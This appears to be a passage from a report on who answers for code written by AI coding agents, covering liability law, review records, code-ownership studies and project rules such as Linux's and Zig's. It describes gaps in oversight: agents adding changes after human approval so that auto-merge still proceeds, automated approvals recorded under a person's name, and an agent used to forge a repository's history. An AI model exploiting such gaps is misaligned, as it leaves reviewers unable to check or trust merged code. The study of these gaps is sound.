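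That responsibility is about to grow in the European Union. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software and AI systems as products. Voss explains in a blog post that this puts software under the no-fault rules that have long applied to goods such as kettles. If a bug introduced by an agent makes a heating controller start a fire, the homeowner has to show that the controller was defective and caused the damage, but not that a developer was careless. The manufacturer can't avoid liability on the grounds that an agent wrote the code.

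Ada's customer would probably get nothing under this directive, which covers injury, property damage and loss of private data, but not a business's lost sales. To recover those, the customer would have to rely on its contract with Ada's company.

Voss adds that courts may presume a defect if a producer cannot show that it followed required processes, and concludes that a failure to review in effect becomes evidence against the producer. That depends on whether review was required for the product. Still, a company that expects to defend itself in court has a new reason to record how it checked its code.

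### Whether anyone can prove that the code was checked

Farrag and Saber examined what those records would contain. They divided the path of a change into nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the checks, reviewing, approving, merging, and deploying. For each event, they compared providers' terms with the documentation for GitHub's controls and for four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code). They asked who may act, who is recorded as having acted, who must check, who bears the consequences, and what evidence remains.

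The contracts make users responsible for output in general, without specifying whether they should check it when they approve a plan, review a pull request or release the code. None of the nine events appears in the contracts as a step in writing software. The word "assignment", for example, refers to transferring the agreement or a licence.

The platforms keep a record of the commit, the pull request, the approval and the merge, which shows that somebody acted. But Farrag and Saber found no documented record, at any of the nine events, that the user had carried out the check required by the terms. By default, automated workflows do not run on a Copilot pull request until a person with write access clicks to approve them. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the workflows run whether or not they do.

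A reviewer's approval can cover code the reviewer never saw. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it has the required approvals and passes its tests. If an agent with write access adds another change after the reviewer approves, the automatic merge can still go ahead. Two settings would prevent this, but they appear to be off by default.

GitHub's audit log deletes entries after 180 days and does not distinguish an approval from a review that only comments. But GitHub also keeps approvals with the pull request itself, and these do not disappear after 180 days. Farrag and Saber therefore go too far when they conclude that, seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed a change and why. A company could still find out that Gil's account approved the limiter, though not what he had considered, if anything.

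The conclusion that there is no record of checking also rests on what vendors document. Later readers refuted five of the researchers' eight original claims that vendors did not document something, so a page the researchers missed could weaken this conclusion too. But it fits the experience of Bashi AI, the London startup described earlier, where GitHub's history could not show whether a person or an agent had decided each approval.

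A better record would be hard to design because reading code leaves no trace by itself, and a ticked compulsory box marked "I have checked this" would be weak evidence that anyone had. Records can also be forged. One team in Pinto and colleagues' course had an agent write specifications that were supposed to predate the code, then rewrote the project's history to make the dates fit. The researchers found several signs of the forgery, including the team's recorded request to the agent and GitHub's separate log of such rewrites.

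### An approval that no person gave

The clearest conflict between a contract and a record in Farrag and Saber's study involves Cursor. Clause 1.4 of its terms makes the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Cursor also sells a product that can do this evaluation. It estimates a pull request's risk, applies the customer's criteria, and approves the change if the risk is below a chosen limit.

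Suppose Ada's company starts using this product in March, and Ben sets the limit. In October, Ada's agent opens a pull request that changes the request limiter. The product rates the change as low risk, finds no objection from Cursor's other automated reviewers, and approves it, although no person has evaluated the code. The change merges, and the customer is locked out that weekend.

Under clause 1.4, the company still bears the risk. Clause 1.7 makes the user solely responsible when Cursor runs code without manual review, but approving a pull request is not running code, and no clause specifically covers automatic approval. Farrag and Saber do not think Cursor contradicts itself. Someone with a duty to check can normally delegate the checking while keeping the duty, and Cursor warns in its documentation that the product does not replace a full code review.

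If someone later asks what happened, the company might offer the approval as evidence that it evaluated the change, but the approval looks the same whether a person or the product made the decision. Depending on how the company set it up, the product may act through a shared service account or with the login of the person who configured it. In the latter case, the approval could appear under Ben's name even though he never saw the change. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks an action as an agent's, but it is unclear from the documentation whether that field would be set here.

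Cursor's customers have to switch this product on, and it withholds approval if another of Cursor's automated reviewers has reported a problem that needs human review. It may also be better at spotting dangerous changes than a human reviewer with forty other pull requests waiting. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let Copilot's code review approve pull requests too. That option is also off by default.

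### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004, long before coding agents existed, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what a machine does because they control it and can predict its behaviour. If a machine behaves in ways its operator could not predict, it seems unfair to blame the operator and makes no sense to blame the machine, so nobody is responsible.

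Ada and Gil could have examined the agent's code before it reached any customer. It sat in a pull request, and it would have behaved the same way in a test as it did that weekend. They were therefore in a better position than someone operating a machine that changes its behaviour while in use. Ada could not have predicted every line of the limiter, but that does not by itself create a gap in accountability.

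The gap becomes more plausible when people cannot realistically examine the code. In the Cursor example, Ben chose a risk limit in March without knowing which changes would come in October. Farrag and Saber note that this meets only part of Matthias's description. A program made the judgement, but the documents do not show whether Ben could have foreseen what it would approve. If he had tested it on hundreds of old pull requests, he would have had a good idea of what to expect.

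The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described a different danger, which she called the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. That person is usually the one nearest the failure, even if they had little control over it.

Reviewers risk ending up in this position. If a bug got through at the company that He and colleagues studied, the pull request would show which reviewer approved the change, but not which executive set the target that helped double each reviewer's load. People discussing the failure could easily focus on whether the reviewer had been careless. More care might have caught that bug, but no reviewer could have given every change the attention it used to get.

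Farrag and Saber find that the documentation sets up the conditions for a crumple zone, in which people take the blame for failures they had little control over. Copilot's commits, for example, list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, while the contract terms place responsibility on the human side. How much control people have depends largely on settings that somebody else may have chosen. But the terms mostly concern companies, so they are not evidence that individual developers get the blame. None of the studies described here tracked what happened to people after a real failure.

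### Answering for work that nobody inspected

One reply to Matthias is that organisations have always answered for work their managers did not inspect. The head of a construction firm does not check every weld, and the director of a hospital does not watch every operation, but both answer for hiring competent people, training them, setting a reasonable pace and checking samples of the work. Software companies have shipped code from contractors and open-source projects for decades without reading all of it. On this view, an agent is one more source of work that the company chose to rely on, and the company must answer for that choice.

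For outsiders, the reply is convincing. The customer who was locked out doesn't need to know who wrote or read the limiter, because the company sold the service and can be asked to fix the problem. The Product Liability Directive takes the same approach to dangerous products. A company that profits from releasing code faster than its staff can read it cannot reasonably claim that nobody is responsible for the resulting failures.

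Inside the company, the comparison with employees is weaker. A manager who has not inspected a weld can question the welder, whose job and reputation were reasons to be careful. Each person in the chain answers to the next. An agent cannot be part of that chain because, as the engineers told Alami and colleagues, nobody can hold it to account. The company can still test an agent, track its failures and stop using it, much as it would with a machine. But a person then has to care whether the code works, as the welder cared whether the weld would hold.

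The reply also doesn't justify blaming Gil. Managers answer for uninspected work because they decide who does it, how fast, and with how much checking. A reviewer who can't slow the agents down or refuse a change without missing a target has made none of those decisions. If the argument shows that the company is responsible, the people who set the targets and bought the tools should answer for the code before the reviewer who approved it.

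Camargo suggests asking several separate questions about a failure instead of settling on one culprit. In the essay's example, a model writes a division by zero, a developer approves it without paying close attention, and a student cannot enrol at a university. Investigators have to ask who produced the faulty expression, which controls should have caught it, who owed the student a working service, and who must restore that service. Each question can have a different answer, and knowing who wrote the code answers only the first.

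The agent produced the fault in the limiter, but the company owed the customer a working service and must explain why it failed. Ada should answer for what she asked the agent to do and for how she tested the result. If the company used automatic approval, whoever chose the risk limit should explain why a change that could lock out customers counted as low risk. Gil should answer for his approval if he had enough time to read the change and the authority to reject it. If he had neither, whoever required his approval for merging and left him no time to read the change should answer instead.

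## Accountability structures tested on human teams

A company can avoid some arguments about blame by deciding, before anything breaks, who must review a change and who is accountable for it. Some teams name an owner for each part of the code, while others make everyone responsible for all of it. Researchers have tested several such arrangements on human-written code. The best experiments measured review speed. The studies that counted defects only observed what teams were already doing, so the evidence is weakest on defects, the outcome companies care about most.

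### Naming the owners of each file

A GitHub project can use a file called CODEOWNERS to assign people or teams as owners of files and folders. If Ada's company lists Gil as the owner of the request limiter's folder, GitHub asks him to review any pull request that changes something in it. The pull request can still be merged without an owner's approval unless an administrator has turned on a setting that requires it.

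Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, found a CODEOWNERS file in 675 of the 10,000 projects with the most stars on GitHub. Most were short, and 40 per cent had a single rule, which nearly always assigned the whole project to the same owners.

The researchers then examined 844,492 pull requests from 222 of these projects, up to October 2024. Named owners had reviewed, approved or merged 19 per cent of them. The true share is higher, because GitHub hides team membership, and about two thirds of the pull requests that changed owned files changed only those owned by teams. Where the researchers could see individual owners, an owner had approved 41 per cent of the relevant pull requests in the median project, and at least 90 per cent in 15 of 120 projects. Those 15 may have made owner approval compulsory, but GitHub doesn't publish the history of that setting.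 The study therefore shows what happens when a project names owners, but not what happens when it requires their approval.

Named owners are often not the people who wrote the code. Of 10,287 individual owners, 79 per cent were not among their project's 100 most frequent committers. This is weak evidence about ordinary projects, since the median project named one individual and nearly all of these owners came from projects with longer lists. Some owners held the role in name only. The researchers looked up ten owners from outside the top 100, and three had made no commits, pull requests or reviews in the project between 2022 and 2024.

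Adding the file did change who reviewed. In the 139 projects that named individuals, the owners did 26 per cent more reviewing per pull request in the year after the file appeared than in the year before. Total human reviewing per pull request hardly changed, so the owners took over work that other people had been doing.

| Who did the reviewing | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Owners named in the file | 20% | 25% |
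| Others who had written at least 5% of a file | 45% | 32% |
| Everyone else | 35% | 43% |

Adding the file does not explain why people outside both groups gained more than the named owners did. The projects were growing, with 27 per cent more pull requests in the second year, and newcomers may have done some of the reviewing. Lulla and colleagues did not compare them with projects without the file, so they could not separate its effect from that of growth. They also did not measure defects.

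GitHub picks the reviewer by the location of the changed file, whether a person or an agent wrote the change. But the approval may be less informed when an agent wrote it. When people wrote the code, a named owner who barely knew it could ask an author who did. If agents wrote the code in the folder, Gil may be the only person expected to understand it. If he is also the only listed owner and agents triple the number of pull requests, all of them will wait for him.

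### Keeping the list of owners current

Lists of owners go out of date as people change teams. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, the system Facebook, now Meta, used to deal with this. Ownesty covers source files, database tables, software configurations and hundreds of other kinds of asset, and it suggests a new owner when the listed one no longer seems suitable.

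Ownesty uses logs of who has worked with each asset, for example who changed a file or used an administrative tool on a database. The engineers trained models on earlier ownership suggestions that someone had accepted or rejected. They preferred simple models, such as short decision trees, because people have to understand a suggestion before they agree to it. An engineer might see an explanation that Ownesty would have suggested her as the owner if she had touched the file in the last two days.

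A company might automate this because of the volume of changes. One kind of asset, scheduled data-processing jobs, had about 100,000 items and roughly 10,000 changes of owner in four months, some of them from a deliberate effort to clean up the records.

An owner in this system can be a person, a team or an on-call rotation, whose members take turns responding when something fails. Ahlgren and colleagues call individuals and on-call rotations the most important kinds of owner in practice. There is a good argument for making the people who build a service answer its alarms, because they then learn how the software breaks and have a reason to prevent failures that would wake them. But the paper gives no failure rates, so it can't show whether assets with an on-call owner fail less often.

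The incentive should still work when agents write the code, because it acts on the people who decide what to merge. However, an engineer who passes every alarm to an agent will be woken just as often but may learn little about why the service failed. Ownesty's suggestions could also get worse. If an agent edits a file while using Ada's account, the log will attribute the edit to her, and Ownesty may recommend her as the owner of code she has never opened.

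### Insisting on discussion during review

An owner's approval means little if the owner does not engage with the change. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) tested whether engagement was associated with fewer defects. They studied two releases of Qt and one each of VTK, which draws three-dimensional graphics, and ITK, which analyses images. They counted the defects fixed in each component (a directory) in the six months after release. Their regressions controlled for size, complexity, churn, earlier defects and authorship.

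The share of a component's changes that had been reviewed was a weak guide to its quality, and was significantly related to defects in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, every change had been reviewed in 90 per cent of all components, and in 87 per cent of the components that turned out to have defects.

The researchers then looked only at components in which every change had been reviewed. They measured the share of changes that only the author had approved, the share that someone approved faster than 200 lines an hour, and the share with no comment from another person. They excluded VTK because too few of its components qualified. In all three remaining releases, components with a larger share of undiscussed changes had more defects. The share of self-approved changes was linked to defect counts in one release, and the share of hasty approvals was linked to them in another.

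The study's best-known figure is that poor participation is associated with up to five additional defects per component. This figure applies to components of Qt 5.0 in which at least 84 per cent of changes were approved only by their own authors. The researchers rounded every prediction up to the next whole number, so 4.1 defects would count as five. Their report that a typical component of Qt 5.1 should contain a defect once 13 per cent of its changes lack discussion therefore means only that the model predicted more than zero defects.

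Differences in the code that gets little review could explain some of the relationship. The nine Qt components that support serial ports had many defects and almost no reviewed changes, but developers had started them in an experimental area with looser rules, so their code may have been less mature to begin with. But difficult changes probably attract more comments, which should link discussion to more defects. The researchers found the opposite, so the result deserves some weight.

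The same models add a little to the evidence on ownership and defects, because the number of minor contributors remained related to defects in every release, as in Windows. However, the researchers left out the total number of contributors because it overlapped too much with other measures, so the number of minor contributors may partly reflect that total.

In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues extended the work to reviewers' expertise in the area they were reviewing and found that it was also significantly linked to quality.

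### What reviewers find, and what they need to know

Review discussion may be associated with fewer defects even though little of it is about defects. For *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 people at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by topic. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, given by 44 per cent of the programmers. But only 14 per cent of the comments were about defects, while 29 per cent suggested improvements such as clearer code. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned small errors of logic, such as a wrong condition. Six concerned high-level problems and five concerned security.

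These percentages don't show how many bugs the reviewers missed, and one comment about a security flaw can justify many about variable names. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, which excludes cases where a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. Still, these results give little support to a company that relies on review as its main defence against deep design faults.

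The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. Nine in ten of the surveyed programmers said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 per cent said people who knew the files gave different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. One programmer wrote, "With code I am familiar with I have more to say."

This may reconcile the two studies. A reviewer who comments has usually understood something about the change, so the share of changes that reviewers discussed may partly measure how well people knew the component. If so, a company can't get the same benefit by making comments compulsory. McIntosh and colleagues excluded comments from automated tools, but an agent can now draft a comment that a person posts without reading much of the code.

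When confused, the reviewers Bacchelli and Bird interviewed often went to talk to the author. This helps less when an agent made the choices that need explaining. A team applying the Qt findings to agent-written code would also have to count Ada's approval of her own agent's change as self-approval.

### Giving a review to one person

Developers often ask a whole team for a review because they don't know whom to pick or don't mind who does it. Each member may then assume somebody else will do it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial of a remedy at Meta.

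The trial covered 12,500 authors. When authors in one half assigned a review only to a team, the system also assigned it to one person, picked at random from the three most suitable. The time that changes spent waiting for review or under review fell by 11.6 per cent. The time reviewers kept each change open on their screens did not change significantly, so they don't appear to have rushed. Reviews that already had a named person did not slow down significantly, though one developer had worried that the new assignments would delay other reviews.

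The researchers assigned the new system at random, so this is the strongest evidence in this area that an accountability structure caused a change in behaviour, specifically in speed. They did not count defects or ask whether the chosen reviewers felt more responsible, and the speed may have changed simply because a request addressed to one person is harder to overlook.

The remedy doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so it should work for agents' changes too. But it could shorten the queue without making anyone read more closely. It also puts one person's name on the approval, and it would be unfair to blame a failure on someone a program picked at random from three candidates.

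Meta's earlier system for suggesting reviewers relied heavily on who last changed the lines, and it kept suggesting people who had moved to other projects. Its replacement ranked candidates by several measures, the most useful being how long a candidate had recently spent looking at changes by the same author. That measure accounted for 34 per cent of the model's predictive power, while having changed the same files before accounted for only 5 per cent. In a trial on 82,000 changes, at least one of the new system's top three suggestions took part in the review 73 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the old system.

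The model predicts who will review a change, not necessarily who would review it best. It also assumes that colleagues can get to know an author's work. A reviewer who has spent hours on a colleague's changes knows what that person works on and where they tend to make mistakes. If the system lists a coding agent as the author of changes across the company, the time someone has spent reviewing that agent's changes is much less useful for deciding who should review the next one.

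### Spreading reviews and knowledge

A small group usually does most of the reviewing. Rigby and colleagues cite a study by Hajari and others, who found that a fifth of the reviewers in the open-source projects they studied did four fifths of the reviews. Spreading the work more evenly could ease the load on the busiest reviewers and mean that more people know each part of the code.

In another trial, with 28,000 authors, Meta's system moved busy people down the list of suggestions:

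adjusted score = suitability score ÷ e^(0.1 × workload)

Workload was the time a person had spent reviewing during the past week. The system reordered only the five most suitable candidates, so it never suggested someone just because they were free, and authors could still choose anyone.

The formula cut the top-ranked person's workload by 73 per cent when the researchers tried it on past reviews, but by 18 per cent in real use. Developers often skipped the first person suggested because that person had time but knew too little, and they chose the first name for 20 per cent of changes instead of 30. Reviews did not get significantly faster, although Microsoft had reported a gain of 14 to 21 per cent from a similar system. Ericsson abandoned its own version after checking 47 changes and finding no benefit.

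The gap between 73 and 18 per cent is a reason for caution about any scheme that researchers have tested only on old data, because such tests assume that people will follow the suggestions. Rigby and colleagues raise this objection to Hajari's simulation of the effect of balancing reviews over several years.

Lulla and colleagues also mention work by Mirsaeedi and Rigby from 2020 on choosing reviewers by their expertise to balance the workload and reduce the risks when people leave. A team that wanted to spread knowledge might give a review to someone who knows enough to judge the change but is not already one of the few experts on the file. A careful review of human-written code usually left two people who understood the change, but the reviewer of agent-written code may be the first person to understand it, so the choice of reviewer matters more. This works only if the reviewer reads the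 code, and moving reviews from Gil to a colleague doesn't reduce the total amount of reviewing.

### Sending work to people who know the file

Giving a bug to whoever has worked most on the file seems sensible, and managers may cite *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* in support. For the paper, researchers at the code-analysis company CodeScene studied 48,644 changes to files in 40 private projects at 18 companies. They called a developer who had made less than 10% of the changes to a file a marginal owner, and one who had made more than 90% a dominant owner. Together, these two groups made about half of all changes.

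Marginal owners needed 45 per cent more time for small changes in the worst code than in healthy code. For large changes, they needed 93 per cent more time in the worst code than in code of medium quality. Both figures cover only marginal owners, so they do not show that marginal owners are slower than dominant ones. The time dominant owners needed also varied with code quality, but the researchers did not follow this up.

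The worst code accounted for only 1 per cent of the changes, and the researchers rated the effects as small. They judged quality with a measure their own company sells. They found almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.12) between how long a developer had been on a project and how quickly they resolved issues, so there is even less support for sending work to the longest-serving person.

It is still plausible that people who don't know a file struggle more when its code is bad. That would be a problem in components written mostly by agents, because nearly everyone working on them could be a marginal owner by this measure. An agent could help by explaining the code or fixing it, but the data ends in December 2022, before agents could do much of this.

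### Making one developer answer for a whole feature

Most of these structures apply after someone has written the code. Brightsquid, a Canadian health-software company, changed who was responsible for the work from its start. Until March 2020, a product manager broke each user story, a short description of something a customer wants to do, into tasks for the developers. After that, one developer took on each whole story, designed the solution, defined the tasks, brought in colleagues and reported on progress. The product manager explained that success would reflect well on that developer and failure would mean they hadn't fulfilled their responsibilities. This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, since someone judges the result.

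*Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid* compares four projects in the two years before the change and the two years after it. Bug fixes fell from 1,248 to 267 and commits from 2,146 to 680, so bug fixes per 100 commits fell from about 58 to 39. This ratio is a crude measure of improvement because the projects had become much less active and one of them had more bug fixes than commits in the first period. The pandemic also began at the same time as the change. The company said that it tested less before each release and that bugs could increase as a result.

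The researchers used a different result to argue that quality came to depend less on who had worked on a file. Adding minor contributors to a regression explained 18.8 percentage points more of the variation in bugs before the change, but only 4.5 points more after it. However, size, churn and complexity alone explained 64 per cent of the variation in the first period and 86 per cent in the second. That left only 14 points to explain in the second period, so minor contributors could not have added 18.8 points again, whatever the company had done.

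The researchers also surveyed developers outside the company, and 40 completed the questionnaire. Of these, 27 saw a strong or very strong link between accountability and ownership. Asked when they considered themselves the owner of something, 35 per cent chose having written all of it, 22.5 per cent chose having contributed more than others, and only 12.5 per cent chose having been assigned to maintain it.

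For most of these developers, feeling like an owner depended on having done the work, which an agent takes over. Gil may not feel that the folder is his just because his name appears in a CODEOWNERS file. However, 95 per cent felt accountable for the quality of tasks assigned to them, so people may answer for work they were given even without feeling that they own it. Participants in the experiment by Seo and colleagues also accepted accountability for code that felt less like their own.

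Assigning each story to a developer could also work fairly well with agents, because developers answer for the result and were never expected to write all the code themselves. Deciding who answers for shared code would be harder. In the survey, 62.5 per cent of respondents thought the last person to change a shared file should be accountable for maintaining it, but that rule fails when an agent made the last change.

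### Making everyone responsible

Under collective ownership, no file belongs to a single developer. The Agile Alliance, which promotes agile development, considers it every developer's duty to edit any file that needs it. The main attraction is a higher truck factor. If several developers regularly work on the request limiter, the team can cope when one of them goes on holiday or resigns.

*U Owns the Code That Changes* summarises a study at IBM that followed a team of 60 people for 15 months and found that 60 per cent of the files had more than one owner. In a separate study, developers at the software company Pivotal said that collective ownership, where it existed, brought the team together and improved their understanding of the system and the quality of the code. These benefits are self-reported, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also concluded that collective ownership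 is a feeling that managers can't create by decree.

Teams adopt collective code ownership unevenly. In one survey of 109 agile developers, about half used it, but in a survey of 408 people in Finland, it was the least common of 16 agile practices. Code review can provide some of the same protection without giving up named owners. One manager told Bacchelli and Bird that she used review to prepare "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood.

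When a whole group is responsible, each member can wait for another to act. Meta's trial exposed this weakness of collective ownership. But a team can let anyone change any file and still make one named person responsible for each review or alarm.

Coding agents make it easy for anyone to change any part of the code, which is half of this practice. Dee, who has never seen the request limiter, can now have an agent change it in an afternoon. But the protection came from several people knowing the code and feeling a duty to look after it, and asking for one change gives Dee little of that knowledge or sense of duty. For agent-written code, collective ownership would need people to take turns reading, reviewing and repairing each part, since they no longer learn it by writing it.

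### Comparing the structures

None of these studies tested coding agents, so the last column is a judgement based on how each structure works.

| Structure | Study design | Result | Transfer to agent-written code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners named in a file | Before and after, 222 GitHub projects (Lulla and colleagues) | Owners did more of the reviewing, but the total hardly changed; defects not measured | Requests reach the owner as before, but the owner may not know the code |
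| Suggested owners, including on-call rotations | Description of Facebook's system (Ahlgren and colleagues) | No figures on failures | The incentive to prevent alarms should remain; logs must separate agents' work from people's |
| Discussion in review | Regression, four open-source releases (McIntosh and colleagues) | More undiscussed changes went with more defects in all three releases tested | Uncertain, because a comment no longer shows that a person understood the change |
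| Review by people who know the files | Interviews, surveys and 570 comments at Microsoft (Bacchelli and Bird) | 14% of comments concerned defects; programmers said familiar reviewers went deeper | Weak where nobody has learned the code |
| One person assigned as well as a team | Randomised trial, 12,500 authors at Meta (Rigby and colleagues) | 11.6% less time in review | Good for speed; effect on defects unknown |
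| Reviews spread by workload | Randomised trial, 28,000 authors at Meta (Rigby and colleagues) | 18% lower workload for the top suggestion; no faster reviews | Good, but the total number of reviews stays the same |
| Work sent to people who know the file | Observation of 40 private projects (*U Owns the Code That Changes*) | Marginal owners were slower in bad code than in better code | Uncertain, because nearly everyone may be a marginal owner |
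| One developer answers for a feature | Before and after, four projects (*Ownership in the Hands of Accountability at Brightsquid*) | Fewer bug fixes per commit, with several possible causes | Fairly good, because the role never required typing all the code |
| Collective ownership | Case studies and surveys (*U Owns the Code That Changes*) | Developers reported better understanding and quality | Works only if several people keep reading and repairing the code |

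## Rules and controls proposed for agent-written code

Open-source projects, companies and toolmakers have begun to write rules for agent-written code. Some are in force and others are only proposals. Hardly anyone has measured whether they reduce faults or help people understand the code better.

### The Linux kernel's rules

Contributors to the Linux kernel email their changes, called patches, to the maintainers of the affected code. Each patch has a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the work.

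The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* allows contributors to use agents but forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line to a commit. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add that line, and take full responsibility for the code. An agent that looks for bugs must also try to build a reproducer, which triggers the fault on demand, unless the bug is trivial. It must write and check a fix, state what it could not test, and leave submission to a person.

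The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. Contributors should also disclose which tools they used, what they asked for, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. The guidelines exempt spelling corrections, autocompletion and mechanical renaming, but they apply even to a single function that a chatbot wrote.

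If Ada submitted her request limiter to a project with these rules, a maintainer could ask her why it counts calls per minute and refuse the patch if she knew only that the tests passed. This comes closer to accountability in Bovens's sense than naming an owner does, but maintainers don't have to ask, and her signature alone doesn't show that she read the code.

The Linux kernel also used to require an "Assisted-by" line on AI-assisted patches, which at first named the agent and the model. Corbet (2026), a kernel developer, recalled on the project's mailing list that the names were meant to help the project find affected commits if a court ruled against a model's output or a model turned out to tend to produce a certain kind of security flaw. In July, the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) proposed replacing the names with "LLM". The kernel's rules had adopted this change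 by September, so the project could no longer use the line to find a particular model's commits.

Few people complied with the rule. Corbet counted the line on 706 commits in an early test version of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) puts the share at about 10 per cent of 18,533 commits for version 7.3, although developers believed AI use was much more common. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. By early November, the kernel's document no longer included the requirement.

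LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will now be hard to tell whether AI introduced a defect. The post quotes a report that maintainers still want contributors to say how they made a patch, but in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Git does not store that email with the commit, so the information will be harder to find later. But nobody could have relied on the old line to identify AI-written code either, since an agent might have written a commit that lacked it.

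Requiring submitters to understand their patches also does not limit how many they send. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer quit the role over time wasted on poor AI-generated submissions. An agent can write a patch in minutes, but a maintainer may need much longer to find out that the submitter never read it.

### Zig's ban

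The programming language Zig's *Code of Conduct* prohibits code and prose generated by a language model, even if paraphrased. It also forbids contributors from using one to translate text or correct their spelling.

The Zig project's argument against AI contributions is more about people than defects. In *Zig's Anti-AI Contribution Policy*, Tsai quotes an essay by Loris Cro of the Zig Software Foundation, who compares reviewing to poker because a maintainer bets on the contributor rather than on their first pull request. Time spent on a newcomer's mistakes is worthwhile if the newcomer becomes someone the project can trust. Cro argues that reviewing an agent's patch, even a perfect one, doesn't help the project gain such a contributor.

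That argument fits the evidence that people tend to learn less when AI writes their code, but it overstates the loss by treating it as total. In the experiments described earlier, some people who used AI learned about as much as those who worked by hand. Zig also can't reliably enforce the ban, because an unsigned agent commit is hard to tell from a human one.

A ban can also deprive a project of useful work. Willison (2026) reports that Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with its own copy of Zig, made its compilation four times as fast but did not plan to offer the improvement to Zig because of Zig's ban. A Zig contributor replied that the project would have refused the patch anyway because it had implications for the language itself. The example shows that a ban can discourage people from offering work, but not that Zig lost anything in this case.

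### Approval by a senior engineer

A company can require senior engineers to approve agents' changes. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after a series of outages, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented any of those outages. Neither account includes outage rates before and after such a rule.

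*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Linux distribution Debian require a human to review every pull request. The software company StrongDM instead instructs its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

Senior engineers probably know more about which changes are dangerous, but there are few of them. If agents triple the number of changes and only five people may approve them, those five must read three times as much, delay the work, or approve changes they have barely read. The fall in human review at He and colleagues' company suggests the last is a real danger. Requiring senior approval could also give junior engineers less practice in judging code.

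*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they wanted to keep control. It distinguishes AI work that takes effect only after a person approves it from AI work that goes ahead unless a person stops it. Most developers accepted AI doing work under their oversight. The more accountable they felt for a task, the less willing they were to let AI act on their behalf.

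By contrast, developers were more willing to let AI make the decisions in mentally demanding tasks. That is worrying for any sign-off rule, because people may most want to hand over the changes that most need careful judgement. But the survey asked what developers wanted over the next one to three years, and they may behave differently under a deadline or just after an outage.

### Letting low-risk changes through

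If people can't read every change, a company can save their attention for the ones most likely to cause harm. Under risk-based approval, a program or a written rule sorts changes by risk, and those below a threshold merge without human approval. Cursor's automatic approval, described earlier, already works this way.

The threshold can depend on how easily the team could undo a change. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* describes a proposal to loosen the ban at QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, for documentation, tests and mechanical cleanups, which are easy to reverse. Code that other parts of QEMU depend on would still need a maintainer's permission. Under the proposal, someone would still read every change before it merged, but a company could use the same distinction to decide which changes need a reviewer.

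Another way is to compare costs. A human review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the change contains a serious fault, *d* is the share of such faults that the reviewer would catch, *L* is the loss if the fault reaches users, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $50, a serious fault costs $20,000 and reviewers catch 30 per cent of them. A person should then read any change with more than a 0.8 per cent chance of a serious fault. If tired reviewers catch only 10 per cent, the threshold rises to 2.5 per cent.

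So a company that overloads its reviewers can use their poor results to justify removing them. The formula also leaves out what reviewers learn from reading the code, which may be more valuable to the team than the faults they find in an ordinary week. And it depends on good estimates of *p* and *L*. A program that rates changes by size may rate a one-line change to Ada's limiter as low-risk, although it could lock out every paying customer.

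Whoever sets the threshold decides how many failures the company will risk in exchange for speed. That person should know what an outage would cost, have the authority to slow the agents down, and be accountable for changes merged without anyone reading them. They also need to check the threshold regularly, because if a vendor updates the model that rates the changes, the same threshold could let through different code.

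Risk ratings can also help reviewers decide what to read first. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a review tool, designed with 17 practitioners, that rates the risk of each file and line. The reviewer starts with an overview of the change, moves to individual files, and then looks closely at the risky passages.

A later survey received 97 responses, but the researchers discarded 54 because they appeared to come from a language model. Of the 43 remaining respondents, 63 per cent expected the design to reduce their effort. The respondents had only watched an animation of it, and about a third had attended the earlier workshops. Nobody has tested whether the ratings help reviewers find real faults or cause them to skip faulty lines.

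### Stored evidence of how an agent worked

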